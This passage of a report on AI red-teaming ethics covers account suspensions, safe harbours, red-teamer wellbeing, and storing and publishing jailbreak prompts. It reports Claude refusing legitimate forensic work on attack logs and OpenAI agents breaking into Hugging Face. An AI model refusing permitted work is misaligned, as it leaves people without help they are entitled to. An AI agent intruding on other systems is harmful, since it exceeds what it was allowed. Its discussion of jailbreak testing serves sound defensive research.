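### What a researcher loses

Few researchers use a model only to attack it. Their accounts may also hold conversations, code and unfinished analyses from other projects, and they may depend on the model for work unrelated to safety. Longpre and colleagues think this dependence deters many people from adversarial testing altogether.

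Colleagues can lose access too, for example if a laboratory runs several projects through one API key (a code that identifies the account behind a program's queries). Real America's Voice had used its account for scripts, graphics and coding, and its vice president said it received no warning.

A researcher can limit some of the damage from an account suspension by regularly exporting her data while the account still works, as Kiến Thức advises. She can also ask the provider for a separate account for the study.

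A suspension partway through can also spoil the results. Suppose the provider closes her account after 1,200 of the 2,000 prompts. If she had sorted them by subject, the 800 missing prompts might include every question about weapons, and her success rate would apply to a different set of attacks from the one she meant to test. If she had shuffled them first, the 1,200 would still be roughly a random sample. With a true success rate of 4%, her margin of error would rise from about 0.9 to 1.1 percentage points. Shuffling wouldn't help if she were comparing a product before and after a repair, because the suspension would leave her with no results from the repaired version.

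Fear of suspension stops some studies from taking place, which lawyers call a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because abandoned projects leave no record. In the discussions behind the 2024 paper, researchers described delaying work, copying what earlier researchers had done without being penalized, and choosing milder attacks over more dangerous ones. Some shared their findings only with close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish. These reports are plausible, but they come from the same imperfect sample as the reports of suspensions.

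Social media research, where the conflict is older, provides better evidence. The 2024 paper cites a news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X, formerly Twitter, because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. This shows that company policies can deter research, but not how strongly AI companies' policies do, because X threatened legal action and not only the loss of an account.

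### The move to open-weight models

Researchers can avoid the risk of suspension by working on models they can run themselves. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues noted that much adversarial research used Meta's Llama 2 because researchers could download it and attack it without an account. OpenAI's models were the other common choice because so many people used them.

The 2026 restrictions have given security specialists a similar reason to switch. Matt Brown, a security consultant, told IBTimes UK that overcautious safeguards were pushing him to invest in his own hardware and other models. He used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor on his propane tank. According to the standfirst to Koebler (2026), in *Reverse Engineer Anything*, the future of hacking one's own devices lies in local and open-weight AI.

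凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude, but Claude often refused because the logs contained attack code. Hugging Face moved the work to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,000 actions. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials and attack data away from another company. Nobody had suspended Hugging Face, but the refusals had the same effect of sending legitimate work to a local model.

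An open-weight model is often a good substitute for these jobs, because the user wants an answer about a television or a log file and doesn't care which model provides it. It is a poor substitute in research on whether a particular commercial product can resist jailbreaks. If researchers test mainly the models they can download, the public will learn more about those models than about the products most people use. Switching to open-weight models may therefore protect researchers but leave commercial safeguards with fewer outside critics.

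### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts. Both would cover any model behaviour that the usage policy forbids, so they would apply to jailbreaks as well as conventional security flaws.

The legal promise would commit the company to treating the research as authorised access under US computer-crime law. The company would also waive the terms that forbid the research and copyright claims about bypassing its safeguards. In return, the researcher would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

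The co-authors argue that the risk of legal action is real, and point out that OpenAI accused *The New York Times* of hacking after the newspaper sued it over copyright. That accusation came during a lawsuit between two large companies, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI would sue an academic over old jailbreaks. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution. The co-authors recommend that governments address that risk separately, particularly for tests that might produce illegal images.

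In 2024, Anthropic and Meta kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a security researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition of a legal safe harbour to be that the company does not have this power. They are right, because a researcher needs protection most when her findings embarrass the company, which is also when the company's judgement of her motives is least reliable.

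A legal safe harbour alone would do little for someone with 2,000 old prompts, whose most likely loss is their account. The technical promise addresses this by committing a company to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, review applications for access quickly and independently, and restore any account it suspended by mistake.

The co-authors suggest two ways to put it into practice. In one, universities or non-profits, rather than the company, would approve researchers. Each organisation would have its own API keys and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. This would reduce favouritism, which the co-authors see as a problem in existing access programmes, but a company could still choose only a few friendly partners and leave out its critics.

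In the other proposal, a researcher would register her study before starting, giving her affiliation, API key, the dates and the forbidden subjects she planned to test. If the company's systems flagged her account, its staff would look for a registration. They could suspend her if they found none, and would otherwise check whether she belonged to a recognised institution, whether her queries matched the plan and whether she had followed the disclosure rules. They could still suspend her if they had concerns, but would have to explain these to her institution, and she could appeal to an independent reviewer.

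This plan suits replaying known prompts unusually well, because the researcher can list exactly what she will send. A reviewer could then compare the list with the account's records. She should not give the provider the prompts before the test, because it might block them, but her university could hold a sealed copy.

The plan suits independent researchers badly. Southen was an artist and log4j is known only by a pseudonym, so neither would clearly meet the requirement to belong to a recognised institution. The plan might therefore have failed to protect the only suspended researcher the paper names. The suggested 30-day deadline for appeals is also long. OpenAI restored log4j's account in 11 days, and even that delay would ruin a study timed to follow a product update.

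A company that adopts the plan should keep every safeguard on for registered researchers, so that they test the same product that ordinary users get. It should promise them only that the resulting flags will not lead to a ban.

### Misusers who claim to be researchers

Longpre and colleagues see distinguishing researchers from misusers as the main challenge for a technical safe harbour. Simply asking users to declare that they are researchers would not be enough. Suppose a provider flags 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to researchers and the rest to misusers. If all the researchers and 10% of the misusers claim an exemption, 990 of the 1,090 claims are false.

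The co-authors reply that protection would depend on what people did, not on what they called themselves, and they make the same point in a summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An investigator would look at the conduct afterwards. Anyone who broke the law, ignored the disclosure rules or harmed other users would lose protection, so the company could still act against misuse.

That reply works well for the legal promise. Lawsuits come after the event, when a court can examine the records, and a company loses nothing by waiting to see whether the person reported her findings. It works less well for account suspensions, which are partly meant to stop people from getting more dangerous answers. If a provider learns that someone was not a researcher only after he has obtained working instructions for a weapon, it is too late to keep them from him.

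The co-authors partly accept this point, allowing that some exemptions may need review in advance. Registration would greatly reduce false claims. If only one misuser in a thousand could get a university to vouch for them, the same 10,000 accounts would produce about ten false claims beside the 100 genuine ones. The company could also exclude the most dangerous subjects, or handle them only through supervised programmes, and still apply the idea to everything else. These figures are guesses, and the co-authors acknowledge that the trade-off between wider access and misuse needs more empirical study.

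Providers already vet people in cybersecurity. CafeF describes OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives approved defenders access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's own tests, that model completed 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI appears willing to relax its safeguards substantially for people it has checked. But OpenAI decides whom to approve and, as with Anthropic's verification programmes, approval covers professional work, not testing the public safeguards.

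### HackerOne's framework and the reporting of flaws

In January 2026, HackerOne turned part of the legal proposal into standard wording that any of its customers can adopt, called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it, according to HackerOne (2026). They also grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and support the researcher if a third party brings a legal claim.

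HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the US Justice Department's policy on security research does not necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on this. HackerOne's framework lets companies offer some clarity themselves while the official position remains uncertain.

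A company that adopts it can display a banner on its HackerOne profile. HackerOne's announcement named no adopters, although it listed Anthropic as a customer. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept tighter control over their research programmes, and that neither had responded to its request for comment. Researchers can check a provider's profile for the banner, since being a HackerOne customer does not mean that the provider has accepted the terms.

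The framework also leaves two gaps for her. First, the announced commitments do not include a promise to keep accounts open, so she would have to check whether the exemption from the terms of service covers suspension. Second, a company can authorise tests only of AI systems it owns or controls. If a shop adopts the framework for a customer-service chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model, it can't waive OpenAI's rules. Her jailbreaks would still reach OpenAI, which might suspend the shop's account.

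*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and other researchers, extended the 2024 proposal. It recommended standard reports for flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws and include a legal safe harbour, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Standard reports would help providers reproduce problems and give a researcher some evidence of good faith if the provider later questions her account.

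The shared system would be especially useful for jailbreaks, because the same prompt can work on several companies' models. A researcher who finds that an old jailbreak still works on three products now has to find the right channel at each company and follow three sets of rules. Companies whose products she did not test may never hear about it. A shared system would let her report the flaw once, but it would also send working attack text to more organisations, so its operators would need to strictly limit who could read the reports.

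## Storing, viewing and publishing attack content

An offline evaluation keeps 2,000 attacks away from live models but leaves them on the researcher's computer. Somebody has to read at least some of them to check the labels, other people may obtain the file, and the researcher has to describe its contents to strangers in the paper. If she has also run the prompts on a local model, she has a second file containing harmful answers, which is usually more dangerous than the first.

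### What reading the material does to people

Most of the evidence about people who read harmful text for a living concerns content moderators, who review posts for online platforms. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) compared two groups of moderators, one of international contractors and one in the United States, with technical support and data-labelling workers. It concluded that the work potentially puts some moderators at heightened risk of mental health problems, but not that the work causes those problems, because nobody had assessed the workers before they started the job.

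Red-teamers have received much less attention. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of their work, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still describes the research as limited. One of the few studies to include red-teamers is *AURA* (2024), by Zhang, Amores and colleagues. Between June and August 2023, they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22.

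On average, the people surveyed rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. But people who spent more hours working with harmful material tended to sleep worse. The correlation was 0.36 for hours per week and 0.43 for hours without a break, so hours without a break accounted for about 18% of the variation in sleep ratings. Some people described lasting effects in their own words, including feeling guilty outside working hours and being unable to watch films about crimes against children.

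These results are weak evidence about red-teamers. Only nine of the 67 participants did any red-teaming, and only four did nothing else. Zhang and colleagues recruited through companies and personal referrals, so the study probably missed people who had left the work because it upset them. The red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, while most participants spent 30 to 40.

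Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming carries a risk that moderation does not, because red-teamers take on an attacker's point of view and help to create the harmful text. They collected no new data. They draw on research about actors who struggled to leave a role behind, and on soldiers who had killed and later had more symptoms of trauma than soldiers who had not. Those comparisons are a long way from typing into a chatbot. A closer one is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They knew that she was not real, but they showed physical signs of stress even when she communicated only by text. (The signs were stronger when they could see and hear her.)

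It is unclear how far this applies to known adversarial prompts. A researcher who replays a published list doesn't have to invent anything, and one red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that a prepared list was reassuring for that reason, saying "okay, I didn't come up with this". If the researcher only checks labels on stored prompts, her work is more like a moderator's than an actor's, so the moderation studies are the better guide, though her project will probably last weeks rather than years.

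### Limits, masking, choice and support

In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) give the most practical advice for a small research team. They recommend explaining the risks before work starts, talking regularly with everyone who reads the material, limiting how much each person reads, arranging psychological support, and holding a discussion at the end. They based this advice on their own experience and earlier literature, and did not survey research teams or test whether the measures work.

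Reading less of the material has the best support. Zhang and colleagues' survey found a link between exposure and sleep, and Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which those who saw distressing material more often were more distressed. Both findings are correlations, but reading less takes little effort, and a researcher can often do it without losing any data. Kirk and colleagues suggest building and debugging the code on dummy text and loading the real text only when it is needed, which would also keep the attacks away from a hosted coding assistant. No study establishes a safe number of hours, so any daily limit is a convention.

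Masking may do little to protect people who read harmful text. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked 80 people to moderate 100 comments for a fictional news site. A control group of 20 saw the comments as written. Three other groups of 20 each saw a different version: one hid the target of the hatred, one softened the language, and one did both and let readers click to see the original. Mood fell and fatigue rose in all four groups, with no significant difference between them afterwards. Yet 75% of the people asked about the softened language thought it had protected them.

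With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, and a single session of about an hour cannot show whether masking helps over months. Readers of the masked versions rated the hateful comments about 0.3 to 0.4 points less severe than the control group did, but were about as accurate at deciding which comments to remove (75% to 80%, compared with 79%). Researchers who want severity labels should therefore collect them from people who have read the original wording, though they could show the masked version first so that readers can prepare or decline.

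According to Park and colleagues, earlier studies found that blurring or greying images improved moderators' mood without making their decisions worse. These results support blurring images when testing an image classifier, but they don't give reason to expect the same benefit from masking text. People can still tell roughly what a blurred picture shows, whereas they have to understand a sentence before they can judge it.

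Support for letting people refuse certain subjects comes from interviews, not experiments. One of the workers interviewed for *AURA* suggested asking new recruits what they were comfortable with and offering other assignments. An opt-out hardly needs measured benefits to justify it, since readers may have personal reasons for avoiding a subject and should not have to explain them. But it does little good if people who refuse lose pay or their supervisor's good opinion. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that people hired online for small tasks are less likely than employed moderators to have a human resources department or mental health support, and have little recourse if the work harms them. That is a good reason to keep the worst material with the research team instead of sending it to online workers.

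Pendse and colleagues recommend rotating people between kinds of project. They take the idea from advice to managers of social workers, so it is reasonable but untested for red-teamers. One drawback is that a person who moves between subjects reads about all of them.

The evidence about support favours talking with colleagues. In a study of moderators that Pendse and colleagues describe, those who talked to colleagues were less distressed. So were those who had mental health services available, although using the services made no significant difference. The people who felt worst may have been the most likely to seek counselling, so this result does not show that counselling fails. Moderators in other studies avoided counsellors because they feared upsetting them or thought their employer would find out. A team should therefore offer a confidential service outside the project and set aside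 time for people reading attack content to talk to each other.

### Keeping the files

No experiment has compared ways of storing jailbreak prompts, and the usual measures come from ordinary data security. They are still worth taking if the researcher knows which accident each one prevents.

Encryption protects the file if somebody steals a laptop or a backup disk. Once the researcher has unlocked the folder, it no longer stops other software, such as a hosted coding assistant, from reading the file. Access control, which lets only named people open the file, protects against curious colleagues and careless copying, but it fails if someone with permission emails the file to somebody else. Keeping the attacks out of shared code repositories and automatically synchronised folders prevents a more ordinary accident, in which the researcher publishes or uploads them without noticing.

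Material on the most dangerous subjects should have a separate folder with its own key. Most team members don't need to open the weapons prompts, and a mistake with the main folder then exposes a smaller and milder set. Models' harmful answers need the most protection, even when the prompts are public, because they may contain instructions that nobody has published in that form. Kirk and colleagues warn that illegal material, such as child abuse and terrorism content, probably needs safeguards beyond their own guidelines. Possession laws rule out most research storage of child abuse material.

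Researchers who publish test sets sometimes add a unique string of characters, called a canary, to every file and ask AI developers to exclude any document containing it from their training data. A canary helps developers exclude files they collected from the web by accident, but it depends on their cooperation and on every copy keeping the string. The canary is usually lost when a researcher sends prompts one at a time to a hosted model, because her program sends only the prompt.

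A deletion date limits how long all these precautions have to work, but it also makes the results harder to check later. The researcher can delete prompts from a stable public source, because a checker can download them again. Deleting the model's answers is harder to justify, because the model may never produce exactly the same ones again, and without them nobody can check whether the judge graded them correctly. She can keep the answers until other people have had a fair chance to check the grading, and delete answers about weapons sooner.

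### What a provider receives

Sending a test item to a hosted model discloses it to the provider. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) measured how often this had happened in published research on ChatGPT. They collected 255 papers from late November 2022 to early October 2023 and found 212 relevant. In 90 of these, or about 42%, researchers had used the ordinary web interface, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what people typed. These papers had exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets, and more than half of the datasets had leaked almost completely.

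These totals count the examples that OpenAI could have used for training, because nobody outside the company knows how many it did use. They are also approximate. Balloccu and colleagues assumed that researchers had sent everything unless their paper mentioned taking a sample, which may exaggerate the total, and they could not count unpublished experiments. They did not count API queries, because OpenAI's policy by then excluded such content from training, though it had allowed it before March 2023.

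That change is a good reason to check the current terms before each study and save a dated copy. A provider that promises not to train on API data can still store the text for a time, and its staff can still read exchanges that its safety systems flag. Attack prompts are unusually likely to be flagged, so she should look for separate rules on flagged content. She needs to know whether the provider keeps that content for longer than the general storage period, and whether it may use it to train safety classifiers even if it does not train its chatbots on it. A setting that turns off training in a consumer account does not answer either question.

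Balloccu and colleagues also explain why a provider could not easily remove test items from its training data. Researchers often shorten or alter the items and surround them with instructions, so a search for exact copies would miss many of them. The instructions may make the text more useful for training, because they explain the task. In the worst cases, researchers had included the correct answers.

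Known jailbreaks are already public, and the provider may have had them for years. The researcher discloses her own work: her labels, her grading criteria, any new prompts she has written, and her choice of which attacks belong together. If the provider trains a safeguard on this material, its customers may benefit, but the set is then contaminated as a test of that safeguard. She can keep part of the set off all hosted services and later compare results on the two parts. The held-back part should include most of her new prompts, because they aren't public yet.

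Balloccu and colleagues ask researchers to report any leak. For an attack set, the report should list the service, the account type, the dates and the items sent, so that later users know which results to distrust.

### What to publish

The ethics statement of *ADVERSA* is a useful example because the study attacked current commercial models. Four of the study's 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. *ADVERSA* withheld the prompts that worked and the descriptions of two of the five harmful goals, offered the full material to other researchers on request, and notified no provider.

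Withholding the exact prompts was a sensible precaution. But the paper also lists the fine-tuned model that wrote the attacks among its releases, and someone with that model could generate new ones. It lists conversation logs too, although the ethics statement says the author did not distribute the generated content. He kept the answers in "secured research logs", but the statement does not say who could open them or when he would delete them. Readers therefore cannot tell how much protection the precautions gave. The statement also concludes that the study needed no ethics review because it had no human subjects, a narrower test than computer-security ethics guidance recommends.

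One independent researcher's choices show that an ethics statement should cover everything a project releases, because a cautious decision about one file can lose most of its value if another file supplies what was withheld. These choices are not evidence of what is normal in the field.

Withholding the text of public prompts prevents little misuse, since anyone can download them. The new and sensitive information is which of them still work, and a list of those becomes more valuable to an attacker as the product gets safer. Suppose 80 of the 2,000 prompts succeed on a named product. An attacker trying them in random order would find the first success after about 25 attempts on average, so a list of the 80 would save him little effort. If only three still worked, he would need about 500 attempts, and the provider would have far more chances to notice him.

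Reporting the results by code number still reveals which prompts worked if the numbers match the order of a public dataset. Replacing each prompt with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the text, also reveals this, because anyone with the dataset can calculate the same fingerprints and match them to the prompts. The researcher can safely report success rates by subject and publish one hash for the whole set, which lets others confirm that they have the same 2,000 prompts. She should hold back the results for individual prompts until the provider has had time to fix the flaws, and share them earlier only with people who need to check them.

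This makes her study a little harder to reproduce, but reproduction requires more than the exact prompts. Of the 212 papers that Balloccu and colleagues reviewed, 192 gave their prompts and 113 gave a working repository, but only 62 reported the model version. When a hosted model changes over time, leaving out the version and the dates can make a study harder to reproduce than leaving out a few prompts. In an offline evaluation, she can publish every verdict if the classifier and the dataset are both public, because a classifier's mistake on a stored prompt does not establish that any product would answer it. She should be more careful if a company uses that same classifier to protect a product, since attackers could start from a list of its misses.

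Kirk and colleagues also recommend printing as few harmful examples as possible, placing a warning at least a page before them, and making clear that the authors do not endorse them. They acknowledge research suggesting that warnings can reinforce harm, but think the benefits probably outweigh this. In hate speech research, they suggest replacing the slur and the name of the group with placeholders, which keeps the sentence structure and removes most of the harm.

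Replacing the request in a jailbreak with a blank can remove the wrong part. The request may be obvious to anyone, while the wording around it makes the attack work, so a reader could fill in the template that remains. It is safer to describe the type of attack in a sentence, cite the public source and print neither the request nor the wording. A warning protects readers from distress but does not prevent misuse.

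Publication can also expose the researcher to abuse. Kirk and colleagues describe waves of online harassment against researchers who published papers on gender bias and online misogyny, including the publication of their private details. A paper on weapons prompts may draw less abuse, but before publishing she can still warn her university's press office and remove her home address and phone number from public pages.

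### A handling plan for the 2,000 prompts

Suppose the researcher wants to test her input classifier offline and might later ask a provider for permission to retest a few prompts. The following plan suits a team of three. Its limits and dates are reasonable choices rather than research findings.

1. Before downloading anything, she writes down what the study will measure, who needs to read the prompts and which subjects it can do without. She removes prompts about child sexual abuse by their category labels or a keyword search, without reading them where possible. She also records the source and version of each dataset, so that she can rebuild the set later.

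2. She divides the material according to the table below. She writes and debugs the code on a dummy file, and closes the hosted coding assistant before she unlocks the real folders.

| Material | Where she keeps it | Who can open it | When she deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts and the dummy file | The ordinary project folder | The whole team | No fixed date |
| Most attack prompts, with their labels | An encrypted folder outside any shared repository | The three readers | One year after publication |
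| Weapons prompts | A second encrypted folder with its own key | The researcher and one reader who has agreed | When the paper is accepted |
| Answers from a local model, if she needs any | A third encrypted folder, left out of automatic backups | The same two people | One year after publication, or on acceptance for weapons |
| Results for each prompt from a live product | The second encrypted folder | The same two people, and the provider | After the provider's fix and any retest |

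3. She explains to the other two readers what the set contains and lets each of them exclude subjects without giving a reason. They agree on a limit of an hour's reading a day, with a short conversation afterwards. She also gives them the details of a confidential support service that does not report to her.

4. She runs the classifier locally before anyone reads much. If it misses 5% of the attacks, the team reads those 100 prompts and a random 200 of the other 1,900, to see whether the labels are right. At a minute each, that takes five hours per person, compared with more than 33 hours to read everything. If all 200 labels in the random sample are correct, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the remaining labels are wrong. If several are wrong, the team reads more.

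5. For anything that needs a language model, such as judging answers, she uses a local one. If she decides that she needs a hosted service, she first checks whether its rules allow the use, then reads its terms on training, storage and flagged content and saves a copy. She sends only the items that the question requires and logs each one. At least 500 of the prompts, including any that she has written herself, never go to a hosted service.

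6. If the provider later agrees to a live retest, she takes the few prompts that bear on the flaw it has repaired. She stores any harmful answer at once in the third folder and tells the provider privately which prompts worked, even if the technique is old. They agree on a publication date before she writes the results up.

7. The paper gives the sources and versions of the datasets, a script that downloads and combines them, one hash for the complete set, the classifier's version and its error rates by subject. It describes the attacks in words and contains no harmful answers. If she has tested a live product, it also gives the model version and dates, but no list of the prompts that still work. The ethics statement explains who read the material, what went to hosted services, what she has withheld and how another researcher can ask for it.

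8. After publication, the three readers meet to discuss what upset them and what they would change next time. On each deletion date, she deletes the files and destroys the encryption key, so that any forgotten backup of the encrypted folder becomes unreadable. A colleague checks that no unencrypted copies remain in downloads, error logs or email.
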